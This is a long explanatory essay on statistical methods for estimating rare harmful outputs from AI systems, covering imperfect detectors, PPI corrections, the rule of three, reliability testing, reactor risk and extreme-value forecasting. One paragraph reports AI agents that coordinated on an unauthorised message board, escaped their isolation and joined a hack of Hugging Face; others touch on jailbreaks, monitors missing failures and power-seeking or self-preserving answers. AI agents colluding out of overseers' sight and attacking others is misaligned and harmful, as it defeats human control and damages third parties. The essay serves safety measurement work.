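Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, looked for such misses in an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automated test program played the customers, in situations such as large group orders and strict diets. A language model scored each conversation on whether the agent had understood the customer, kept to the brand's voice and personalised its service. A separate pass-or-fail check, the "gate", determined whether the conversation counted as a failure. People then read the transcripts in full.

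In the first batch, the human reviewers identified nine recurring problems, and the automated process had caught two of them, a recall of 22% (95% interval 6% to 55%). In a second batch of 100 conversations, the automated gate reported no failures, while the reviewers confirmed 23 defects. Typical problems were an agent that made up items in the customer's cart or did not accept that the customer had confirmed an order. Spotting these requires comparing several turns of the conversation. The automated process did better with errors visible in a single reply, such as an answer in the wrong language.

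The language model detected more than these figures suggest. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, and 114 of those notes described problems with order confirmation or the cart. It had no suitable category for them, so it scored 113 of the 114 under "brand voice". The gate passed all 220 conversations because nobody had connected it to the scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not answer or broke a fixed rule. The "one in five" in the title therefore measures the whole process, and is weak evidence of how many defects a language model can detect. The count of notes does not show that the model detected most defects either, because Zhang and colleagues did not have people check how many of the 125 were right.

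An analyst who had only the gate's result for the 100 conversations, a failure rate of zero, couldn't use the Rogan-Gladen correction to recover the 23 defects, because the formula's numerator would be zero or negative. If the detector never flags anything, its recall and false positive rate are both zero, and the formula becomes 0/0. Every true rate from 0% to 100% would then produce the same record. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a zero from such a gate puts no limit on the true rate unless there is independent evidence from people. Anthropic had this problem with its switched-off classifier. If there were evidence that a detector catches at least half of the relevant defects, a long run without flags would be a reason to think defects are uncommon.

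Zhang and colleagues also consider a hypothetical gate that flags 10% of conversations. With a recall of 18–22% and a false positive rate of 0–5%, the true rate would be between 29% and 56%, three to six times the flagged rate. They rightly call this calculation illustrative, because they never measured the false positive rate. Their recall is also the share of recurring problems caught, whereas the formula needs the share of individual faulty turns. Finally, the test program produced unusually many of the situations the gate handles worst, so the gate would probably undercount less in ordinary use.

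### Combining many machine labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, corrects the flagged rate without estimating recall or the false positive rate. People label a random subset of the records, called the calibration set, and the analyst uses it to measure how far the detector overcounts or undercounts overall:

estimated rate = flagged rate in all records − (flagged rate − human-labelled rate in the calibration set).

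Suppose people read 10,000 of the million conversations and find six harmful ones, while the detector flagged ten of the same 10,000. The detector overcounts by four in 10,000, or 0.04 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 0.1% − 0.04% = 0.06%. A bad detector makes this estimate less precise, but the estimate is still right on average.

A refinement called PPI++ lets the analyst choose how much weight to give the machine labels:

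estimated rate = human-labelled rate + weight × (flagged rate in all records − flagged rate in the calibration set).

PPI++ puts a weight on the detector's labels. A weight of one gives ordinary PPI, and a weight of zero ignores the detector. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples when both use the same calibration set. For yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions. The Rogan-Gladen correction does worse because it divides by recall minus the false positive rate. That difference is small when the detector is poor, so dividing by it magnifies any noise. PPI++ instead reduces the weight and relies more on the human labels.

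Chen and colleagues' formulas can be applied to the first row of the table, where the true rate is 0.056%. With a million machine labels and 10,000 human ones, the standard errors are as follows:

| Method | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.024 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 0.026 |
| PPI | 0.024 |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 0.018 |

The figures are rough, since the 10,000 conversations would include only five or six harmful ones. Still, a million machine labels add little information to the human ones, because half of the detector's flags are wrong. All four standard errors are also several times the naive calculation's 0.003 points.

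Choosing better conversations for people to read helps more. They could still read 10,000 conversations, but take all 1,000 flagged ones and a random 9,000 of the others. If the analyst then weights each conversation by the inverse of its chance of selection, the standard error falls to about 0.008 points. The 9,000 would most likely contain no missed case, which would give an estimate of 0.05%. A single missed case would add about 0.011 points.

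Machine labels can save human effort when failures are more common, but the tester may need more data. In an experiment in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026), the language model GPT-5.6 Luna labelled sessions as successes or failures with 81.56% accuracy. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) saved about 70% of the ground-truth labels, but it needed 8,943 sessions to reach a stopping threshold that took 3,045 with perfect labels.

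Another option is to add assumptions about the detector. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes estimating the failure rate while keeping the judge's recall and false positive rate within bounds derived from data. In the paper's experiments, this helped most when human labels were scarce, but it introduced a small bias. This is another case of the trade-off Manski describes.

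### When the human labels or the calibration set are wrong

Both PPI and the Rogan-Gladen correction assume the human labels are correct. If reviewers overlook a fifth of harmful conversations at random, both methods will estimate a rate that is a fifth too low, and collecting more labels from the same reviewers will not correct this bias.

Human reviewers miss some defects. Zhang and colleagues had two annotators independently read the same 80 conversations. One marked 15 as defective and the other marked nine. They disagreed on eight conversations, and seven of those contained a real defect that one annotator had missed. Reviewers may miss a larger share of harms when harms are rare, perhaps because they stop expecting them. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) discusses the "prevalence effect", which distorts human judgment when positive cases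 are rare. Psychologists have documented it in visual search, where people more often miss targets that seldom appear.

Having several people label each record reduces errors from individual slips. On test items for one Pinterest policy, a majority vote of three reviewers had a false positive rate 1.9 percentage points lower than a single reviewer's. Test items are probably harder than ordinary content, but even a tenth of that difference, 0.19 points, would exceed a harm rate of 0.1%. Voting doesn't help if the reviewers share a misunderstanding or if experts disagree about what counts as harm, as OpenAI's clinicians often did.

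The calibration set also has to represent the records being described. PPI needs a random sample of them, or a sample with known selection probabilities that the analyst can adjust for. The Rogan-Gladen correction is more flexible. An analyst could measure recall on a set in which half the conversations are harmful, which would be much less work than waiting for harmful ones to turn up at random. But this works only if those conversations are as hard to classify as the ones in the log. Suppose a developer measures a false positive rate of 2% on deliberately difficult cases and applies it to ordinary traffic, where 0.1% of conversations are flagged. With a recall of 0.9, the corrected rate is −2.2%. A negative rate is obviously wrong, but a test set that was too easy would give a wrong rate that looked plausible.

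A random sample can also mislead if the analyst ignores how it was weighted. Pinterest estimates a share of views, so a popular post counts for more than one that few people saw. If the labelling model makes more mistakes on popular posts, its error rate per post will understate its error rate per view. Dobi and colleagues therefore draw their validation sample the same way as the main sample and apply the same weights.

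### Does comparing two versions cancel the errors?

Developers often care less about the exact harm rate than about whether a new version of their AI system is safer than the old one. They might hope that the detector makes the same mistakes on both, so that its errors cancel. If recall and the false positive rate really are the same for both versions, the correction formula gives

difference in flagged rates = (recall − false positive rate) × difference in true rates.

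The comparison then shows the right direction of change, apart from sampling error, as long as recall exceeds the false positive rate, but the size of the change is still wrong. Suppose the new version halves the true rate from 0.056% to 0.028%, and the detector has a recall of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.05% on both versions. The flagged rate falls from 0.1% to 0.075%. The developer would report a 25% reduction when the real one was 50%, because both totals include the false alarms. The percentage reduction is correct only if there are no false alarms, in which case equal recall is enough.

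Small differences in the detector's error rates between versions can make their rates of harm appear to differ when they don't. If the true rate stays at 0.056% but the new version's style raises the false positive rate from 0.05% to 0.06%, the flagged rate rises from 0.1% to 0.11%. With a million conversations for each version, that difference would be statistically significant. Assigning users to the versions at random would make the users comparable, but it would not solve this problem because the versions' replies would still differ in style.

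Recall can change because the mix of harms changes. For example, if the old version produces 400 blatant and 400 subtle harms per million conversations, and the detector catches 90% of the blatant ones and 20% of the subtle ones, it flags 440, ignoring false alarms. If the new version produces 100 blatant and 700 subtle harms, the detector flags 230. The total is still 800, but the flagged rate has nearly halved. Such a shift seems especially likely if the developer uses the detector's flags to decide what to fix, since that removes the harms the detector catches.

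*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested whether error rates carry over from one AI system to another. Two small systems, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions with known answers. Two larger ones, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, then judged whether the reasoning led to the right answer, without seeing the answer chosen. Recall here is the share of correct answers that the judge accepted.

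In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but it scored 12.7 points lower on the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large. The judge accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. Fiedler measured the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers and used them to correct both systems' scores with the Rogan-Gladen method, which placed Gemma 3 33.0 points behind (95% interval, 19.4 to 49.3 points behind). This correction increased the error because it divides the raw difference, which already had the wrong sign, by the judge's recall minus its false positive rate on Qwen's answers, which was about 0.38.

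Measuring the error rates separately for each system helped, but neither method gave a reliable estimate of the difference. The Rogan-Gladen interval ran from Gemma 3 being 63.5 points behind to it being 52.8 points ahead. PPI++ put Gemma 3 ahead by 14.9 points, but its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 excluded the true difference. PPI++ also needs separate labels for each system. Fiedler shows that if an analyst reuses one system's calibration set for another and chooses the weight needed to remove bias, PPI++ becomes the Rogan-Gladen correction.

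Raw comparisons are sometimes correct. In engineering, Gemma 4 31B's verdicts gave the true difference of 1.2 points because the judge had underestimated both systems by similar amounts, but nobody could have known this from the verdicts alone. In mathematics, the two systems were almost equally accurate and the tests showed no clear difference in overall judge quality, yet the shared correction still placed Gemma 3 behind with high confidence.

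It is also hard to guess which system a judge will favour. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a judge from the same family as the system it evaluates may share its blind spots and rate it too highly. But in Fiedler's biology and mathematics tests, the judge Gemma 4 31B underestimated Gemma 3, a model from its own family, and overestimated Qwen. Choosing a judge from another company may be sensible, but its errors still need to be measured.

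A developer comparing two versions should therefore run the same detector, with the same prompt, on both sets of logs, and have people label a sample from each. The choice of sample again matters for rare harms. If people labelled 10,000 randomly chosen conversations per version, PPI++ would have a margin of error of about 0.044 percentage points on the difference, too wide to detect the halving from 0.056% to 0.028%. If they instead labelled every flagged conversation and used the rest of the 10,000 labels on unflagged ones, the margin would be about 0.02 points, and a halving would probably be detectable.

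## What does a record with few or no failures show?

For the worst harms, a developer may find no cases at all. Suppose it searches 10 million conversations for cases where its AI system gave real help with a biological weapon, using a detector that would catch every one, and finds none. The naive estimate of the rate is zero, and the textbook standard error is also zero, as if the developer knew the rate exactly. But a system that fails on average once in a billion conversations would also produce no failures in 10 million conversations 99% of the time.

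### The rule of three

An upper bound is more useful than an estimate of zero. If each conversation fails with the same probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n conversations are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

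p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three, which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand brought to doctors' attention in their 1983 article "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons for any series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon with no complications in 100 operations can rule out a complication rate above about 3%, but not one of 2%.

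For 10 million conversations with no failures, the bound is 3 in 10 million. If the AI system has 500 million conversations a year, up to 150 of them could be harmful. The same method works when there are a few failures, but the 3 rises to 4.7 after one failure, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three. If the detector catches only half of the failures, the bound doubles.

### When failures come in groups

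Suppose that the 10 million conversations came from 500,000 users with 20 each, and that each user's conversations either all fail or all succeed. This could happen if failure depends on something about the user, such as a persistent delusion. There are then only 500,000 independent units, so the bound is 3/500,000, or 60 in 10 million. That is 20 times the bound for independent conversations, and it allows for 3,000 harmful conversations a year.

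Most cases will lie somewhere in between. Let c be the average number of harmful conversations among the 20 for users who have any. The rule of three limits the share of such users to 3/500,000, and the harm rate per conversation is that share multiplied by c/20. So the bound is

(3/500,000) × (c/20) = 3c / 10,000,000.

When a log contains no failures, the upper bound on the rate of harmful conversations is 3 in 10 million if affected users have one harmful conversation each and 60 in 10 million if they have 20. The analyst can't estimate the number of harmful conversations per affected user from such a log, because it has no failures to group by user. She has to take that number from another system, from milder harms or from judgment.

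AI agents can fail together on a much larger scale. In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that the agents had coordinated on a shared message board that nobody had authorised. According to UNDEF's summary of the investigation, *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other used the board, and 700 of them later joined the attack.

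The 700 of 1,200 agents that joined the attack can be counted as 700 failures or as one. If each agent is a trial, the failure rate is 58%, with a standard 95% interval of about 56% to 61%. That interval assumes the agents decided independently, but they were reading each other's messages. If the whole group is a single trial, there was one failure in one trial, and the 95% interval for the chance that another such group would attack someone runs from 2.5% to 100%. The count of 700 is some evidence of how readily agents join an attack that others have begun, but one is much closer to the right count for estimating the risk of another attack.

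Whether agents or groups are counted as independent trials also affects what a clean record shows. If a developer ran a new group of 1,200 agents every week for ten weeks without incident, it could claim 12,000 clean trials and an upper bound of 1 in 4,000 on the risk per agent. But if each group succeeds or fails as a whole, the developer has only ten clean trials, and the chance that the next group attacks someone could be as high as 26%.

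### Updates and attackers

The rule of three still limits the average failure probability when stationarity fails, as long as the conversations are independent. If the n conversations have different failure probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of a clean record is about e raised to the power −(p₁ + … + pₙ). A clean record therefore limits the sum to about 3 and the average to about 3/n. The limit on the current rate is much weaker. If the developer updated the AI system just before the last 100,000 of 10 million conversations, and the old version never failed, the new version's failure rate could be as high as 3 in 100,000, which is a hundred times the limit on the average.

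An update meant to fix one problem can cause another. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that an attempted repair may introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program. They think the only way to become confident in a repair is to run the program for a long time without seeing a failure from it. A cautious developer would therefore restart its count of failure-free uses at every update, and with updates every two weeks, the count would never get very high. Most updates presumably leave much of the system's behaviour unchanged, so the old record is still some evidence about the new version, but the developer can't tell from the log how much.

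The pattern of use can change even if the AI system does not. Littlewood and Strigini stress that reliability is a property of a product in a particular environment, and note that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another. Software testers therefore draw test cases with the same probabilities as in real use. That is hard when some users are attackers looking for inputs that cause failures.

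For example, suppose a certain jailbreak, a prompt that gets an AI system to ignore its safeguards, works once in every 100 attempts. If only 50 of the 10 million conversations use it, there is a 61% chance that all 50 attempts fail and the log shows no harmful conversations from it. Then someone posts the prompt on a forum. If users try it 100,000 times the next month, the developer should expect about 1,000 harmful conversations, even though the system has not changed. Attackers also repeat what works, so their successes are not independent.

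### How the prior changes the bound

A confidence bound does not give the probability that the true rate is below it. To calculate that probability, an analyst can use Bayesian inference. She starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what she believed about the rate before seeing the data. She then multiplies the prior by the probability of the data at each possible rate and rescales the result so that it totals 1. This gives the posterior, which expresses what she should believe after seeing the data.

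Two common priors are meant to represent ignorance. The uniform prior treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The Jeffreys prior, proportional to 1/√(p(1−p)), gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1. After 10 million clean conversations, they give these results:

| Prior | 95% upper bound | Average of the posterior | Chance that the next 10 million are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 3.0 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 50% |
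| Jeffreys | 1.9 in 10 million | 0.5 in 10 million | 71% |

The 50% comes from averaging (1 − p)ⁿ over the posterior. For the uniform prior, this average is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is almost exactly one half for any large n. Littlewood and Strigini get the same answer for programs that run continuously. With their version of an uninformative prior, the chance of surviving a further time t after t₀ hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). This is one half when t equals t₀, so a program that has run for a year without failure has an even chance of surviving another year.

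More data will not remove the disagreement between the two priors. The bounds stay at 3/n and 1.9/n however large n becomes, because a record without failures provides no observed rate that could outweigh the prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that different "noninformative" priors can give conflicting advice for this reason, and recommends building whatever is known into the prior. A uniform prior is a strange description of what anyone knows about AI and biological weapons, because it gives a 50% chance that more than half of all conversations provide real help with such a weapon.

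The article also warns that choosing a high bound to be cautious can backfire when someone uses it in later calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* similarly criticises the rule of three, because its pessimism compounds when analysts combine risks. Suppose a developer looks for ten kinds of harm in the same n conversations and finds none. Adding the ten separate bounds gives a total of 30/n. But "any of the ten" is also an event that has not happened in n conversations, so applying the rule of three to it directly gives 3/n for the same quantity. The posterior mean is a better input than the bound for forecasting expected harm. With a uniform prior, it gives 50 harmful conversations in 500 million, compared with 150 from the bound.

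### The classic limits on proving reliability

Engineers met this problem when computers began to control aircraft and reactors. Aviation regulators wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to confirm a failure rate that low by testing. A system that fails in one of every billion ten-hour missions fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so a tester running one copy would wait on average over a million years to see a single failure. Running ten thousand copies would cut the expected wait to 114 years.

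Butler and Finelli also considered fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement, but found that this would take too long too. In an earlier experiment, the failure probability of one program fell from 0.98 per input to 0.00077 as testers removed its first bugs. Butler and Finelli fitted a curve to the decline and extended it to the failure rate a flight control system would need. On that curve, testers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Even this estimate assumes that the curve stays correct far beyond the data.

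Littlewood and Strigini show that later improvements take so long because testers find the bugs that cause frequent failures early, and the remaining bugs rarely cause failures. In test data from a military-style command and control system, nearly twelve times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. In data from some large systems, about a third of the bugs each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

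They also calculate how confident someone must already be for a short test to be enough. If she wants to conclude that a system has even odds of running for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand, she essentially has to believe that before the test starts, because a thousand hours without a failure would hardly change her mind.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the RAND Corporation, did a similar calculation for driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If C is the confidence level and R the probability of getting through a mile without a death, the number of clean miles needed is

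n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R),

which is the rule of three before the approximation. For 95% confidence that a driverless car is no worse than 1.09, it gives 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of just bounding it, would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. For reported injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths, about 4 million clean miles would be enough.

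Even this estimate depends on the unit counted. Driverless Future, a blog, objects that RAND counts deaths when it should count fatal crashes, since one crash can kill several people. It cites 35,091 deaths in 32,166 crashes. Using crashes lowers the human rate by about 8% and raises RAND's estimate of 275 million miles to about 300 million. The correction is small because most fatal crashes kill one person. Whether driverless cars are safer than people is harder to determine, because it also depends on which roads and crashes one compares.

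Sample size need not be the obstacle for large AI systems that it is for aircraft. Within a month, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day could produce the 3 billion conversations with no recorded failure needed to bound its failure rate at one in a billion, although the public would be doing the testing. The bound would still depend on whether the conversations were independent, whether the system and its use had stayed the same, and whether the detector worked.

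The same happened in software testing. Looking back after 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, so doubts about the "test oracle", which decides whether each output was right, had become more important. They also said they had shown only how much operation without failure a given claim requires, and had not set a fixed limit to what testing can show. Other writers had credited them with such limits, for example a failure probability of 1 in 10,000.

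### Choosing the worst prior

An engineer assessing a reactor's shutdown software usually has some evidence before testing begins, such as its design, the team's record and the performance of similar software. That evidence might justify a statement like "I am 75% sure that it fails on no more than 1 in 100,000 demands" (occasions when the software has to act), but not an exact probability distribution over all possible failure rates. Yet the choice of distribution affects the resulting estimate, as the uniform and Jeffreys priors show.

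In conservative Bayesian inference, the engineer states only the prior beliefs she can defend, and the analysis uses whichever prior consistent with them gives the worst result. Bishop and colleagues introduced the method in 2011, and Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao, Kizito Salako and others developed it. Salako and Zhao (2022) explain the basic case in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. The engineer starts with confidence θ that the failure probability is at most ε, a demanding goal. She wants to know how confident she can be, after n tests without a failure, that it is at most b, the less strict level that the regulator requires.

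The worst prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above b. Software much worse than b would probably have failed during the tests, so software that is barely too unreliable is the hardest to rule out. Bayes' rule then gives

confidence = θ(1−ε)ⁿ / [θ(1−ε)ⁿ + (1−θ)(1−b)ⁿ].

With ε at 1 in 100,000 and b at 1 in 10,000, reaching 95% confidence takes this many clean tests:

| Initial confidence in the goal (θ) | Clean tests needed |
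|---|---|
| 10% | 57,000 |
| 50% | 33,000 |
| 75% | 21,000 |
| 90% | 8,300 |

The rule of three would require 30,000 tests whatever the engineer believed. The conservative method requires fewer if the engineer has good reasons for confidence and more otherwise, so it is not always stricter. It shows how much of the final claim depends on θ, which others can then dispute.

The worst prior also depends on the claim. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives the lowest probability that software will handle its next m demands without failing. For the engineer who starts out 75% confident and then sees 20,000 tests without a failure, the formula gives at least a 76% chance that the next 20,000 demands will also be free of failures. The worst prior for this prediction puts the remaining 25% of her belief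 at a failure rate of about 1 in 21,000. The prior that minimises her confidence in the 1 in 10,000 requirement puts that 25% just above 1 in 10,000 instead. Salako and Muhammad conclude that a prior is conservative only relative to a claim, the evidence and a statistical model. An analyst who uses one prior for a whole safety report will therefore not be conservative about all of its claims.

### When more clean tests should lower confidence

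The worst-case calculation still assumes independent tests. Salako and Zhao drop that assumption by adding a second unknown, λ, the probability that the test right after a failure also fails. The tests are independent if λ equals the overall failure probability, and positively dependent if it is higher, which means that failures come in runs. The engineer states how confident she is that the tests are positively dependent.

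The main result, surprisingly, is that a long enough run of clean tests will lower an assessor's confidence in the software if she gives any weight to positive dependence between test results and rules out the software being perfect.

To see why, take the engineer with 75% confidence in the goal and suppose she gives a 1% chance to the worst kind of dependence. In that case the software's failure rate is just above 1 in 10,000, but failures are so strongly clustered that a series of tests which starts clean stays clean. Her confidence that the software meets the 1 in 10,000 requirement then changes as follows:

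| Clean tests | Assuming independence | With a 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 20,000 | 95% | 94% |
| 55,000 | 99.8% | 97.5% |
| 200,000 | Nearly 100% | 91% |
| 500,000 | Nearly 100% | 34% |

At first, the clean tests rule out ordinary unreliable software. But software that fails once in 100,000 demands should fail about five times in 500,000. If there were no failures, the engineer must seriously consider that the tests could not have revealed one. Salako and Zhao suggest that the test cases might have been easier than typical demands, or that the output checks might have missed failures. Anthropic's switched-off classifier is an extreme example.

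The fall to 34% is partly a product of the method. An engineer who believes the failure rate is *at most* 1 in 100,000 may well think it could be 1 in a million, which would fit the clean record much better. The worst prior gives this possibility no weight, because she has not said how likely it is. If she is instead 70% sure that the software has no faults, her confidence levels off at about 98.6% in this example rather than collapsing, since a perfect system and a perfectly clustered one both produce clean tests forever. Simple reactor protection software might justify such a belief. Salako and Zhao do not think software for driverless cars can, because it relies on machine learning to do a complicated task, and the same surely applies to chatbots.

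A few isolated failures can justify more confidence than none, because they show that the tests can detect failure and that failures do not always come in long runs. But each additional failure greatly increases the number of tests needed to support a given claim, and consecutive failures increase it further.

### Counting reactor accidents

Nobody can test a whole nuclear power plant to the point of meltdown, so engineers calculate the risk. In a probabilistic risk assessment, they list the events that could start an accident, such as a pipe break or a loss of power, and the safety systems that would then have to fail. They estimate a probability for each and multiply the probabilities along each chain of failures. They can then estimate the probability of accidents that have never happened, but the estimate depends on whether they listed all the important chains and on how the systems fail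 together. If two safety systems each fail on 1 in 10,000 demands, both fail on 1 in 100 million if they are independent, but on 1 in 10,000 if they always fail together, for example because the same flood disables both.

The best-known early assessment, the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. By the end of 2011, the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years, which would imply about 0.7 core melts at that rate. There had been three major accidents, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, or one in about 4,800 reactor-years. This is about four times the calculated rate.

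Critics of the engineering models see this gap as evidence that the models leave things out. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that conventional hardware assessments ignored design faults, although many accidents in complex systems seemed to come from the design of the equipment or its operating procedures. At Fukushima, one tsunami knocked out the emergency power for several reactors. Defenders of the models can reply that the historical count treats all reactors as alike. The 1975 study covered American plants, Chernobyl was a Soviet design that Western regulators would not have licensed, and operators everywhere changed their plants after each accident.

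The strength of the evidence against the 1 in 20,000 figure depends on what one counts. If the figure were right for every reactor and accidents were independent, there would be about a 4% chance of three or more accidents by the end of 2011. Three reactor cores melted at Fukushima, so counting melted cores instead of accidents gives five, and the chance of five or more is about 0.1%. Leaving out Chernobyl and the reactors of its type gives two accidents in slightly fewer reactor-years, and the chance of at least two is about 16%. Some lists also include partial meltdowns at early reactors, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966, which would strengthen the evidence against the figure.

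## How can harms too rare to have been observed be estimated?

Reactor engineers could estimate the probability of accidents that had never happened because they knew how often pumps and valves fail. A chatbot has no comparable set of parts with known failure rates, and a record with no harms gives only an upper bound on how often they occur. But tests and logs do contain near misses. An AI system picks its words partly at random, so the same question can get a refusal one time and dangerous instructions the next, and some questions are much more likely than others to get a harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these near misses to forecast failures in deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test.

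### From near misses to a forecast

The method starts from the *elicitation probability* of a query, p, which is the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. An analyst can estimate p by asking the same question many times. If she is interested in one exact harmful sentence, she can calculate p directly, because the system assigns a probability to every word it might write next. The forecast then takes four steps:

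1. Draw m evaluation queries at random from the kind that the system will receive, for example from last month's log, and find p for each.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A p of 0.01% scores −2.2, a p of 50% scores 0.4 and a p of 99% scores 4.6.
3. Take the ten highest scores and the share of queries that reached each one, which is about 1/m for the highest, 2/m for the next, and so on. Fit a straight line, log(share) = a × score + b, through the ten points. The slope a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores.
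4. For a deployment of n queries, use the line to find the score that one query in n should reach, which is −(log n + b)/a, and convert it back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of river levels. Its central theorem is that if the distribution of the maximum settles into a stable shape after rescaling as samples get larger, that shape belongs to one of three families. In the Gumbel family, the share of values above a given level falls off exponentially, so its logarithm follows a straight line. Very large values are more common in the Fréchet family than in the Gumbel family, while the Weibull family has a fixed upper limit.

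The theorem doesn't determine which family the scores belong to, or how many queries the analyst needs before her ten highest scores follow the limiting shape. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, partly because of an analogy with training. A language model's prediction error falls in a regular way as developers train it for longer. Searching more queries for the most dangerous one is also a kind of optimisation, so it might follow a similar law. They offer this analogy as intuition and rely on experiments to support the assumption.

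### The same two points, 1.7% or 100%

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The most dangerous has a p of 0.0001, which represents the most dangerous query in 1,000. The tenth most dangerous has a p of 0.000001, which represents the most dangerous query in 100. The developer expects 100,000 queries of this kind after release and wants to know p for the most dangerous of them.

Under the paper's rule, the two queries score −2.22 and −2.63, and the line through these scores continues upwards. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries, n, reduces −log p by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, then 6.1, then 4.1, which corresponds to a probability of 1.7%. Another analyst might instead assume that log p rises linearly with log n. Because p rose a hundredfold with the first tenfold increase in n, she would expect it to rise a hundredfold with each further one.

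| Top query in | Paper's rule | log p linear in log n |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 333 | 0.0014% | 0.0011% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.22% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | 10,000% |

Both rules fit the two observed points exactly. A real evaluation would have ten scores to fit instead of two, but the extra scores would hardly help us choose between the rules, because the rules differ so little between the two points. The scores are also noisy. The highest of 1,000 random scores serves as an estimate of the one-in-1,000 level, but its 95% range runs from the true one-in-270 level to the true one-in-40,000 level.

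The second rule must eventually fail, but it could hold almost up to 100,000 queries. The double logarithm in the first rule keeps p below 100%, which is an advantage, but many other curves also stay below 100%, including one that follows the second rule up to 90% and then levels off.

The choice of rule affects the estimated risk for the whole deployment as well as for its worst query. If each of the 100,000 queries gets one answer, and each rule also describes the less dangerous queries, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 10% under the paper's rule and 100% under the other.

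### How accurate the forecasts were

For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, Jones and colleagues had an AI system write 100,000 queries designed to draw out instructions. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base version of each, calculating for each query the probability that the model would reply with one particular harmful sentence. They then fitted a line to the results from between 100 and 1,000 queries and used it to forecast the highest probability among a further 10,000 to 90,000.

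They compared this with a log-normal forecast, which fits a bell curve to all the evaluation scores and so extrapolates from typical queries instead of the ten most dangerous.

| | Line through top ten | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The straight-line forecast's average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, while the log-normal forecast's 2.4 is a factor of about 250. The straight-line forecast also underestimates the risk less often. But a developer who used it to forecast a worst-query probability of 0.1% shouldn't be surprised if the true value is 5%. Its forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, so for the overall error to average 1.7, the rest must have missed by a factor of more than a thousand on average. Its average error fell from about 2.0 powers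 of ten with 100 evaluation queries to 1.3 with 1,000, whereas the log-normal forecast barely improved.

The gap was wider in forecasts of how many queries would have a p above some threshold, such as 50%. The line was wrong by a factor of about six on average, and the log-normal forecast by a factor of about 4,500. When a curve falls steeply, a modest error in its height becomes a huge error in where it crosses a threshold. However, the two methods did about equally well in some tests of whether an AI system would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions.

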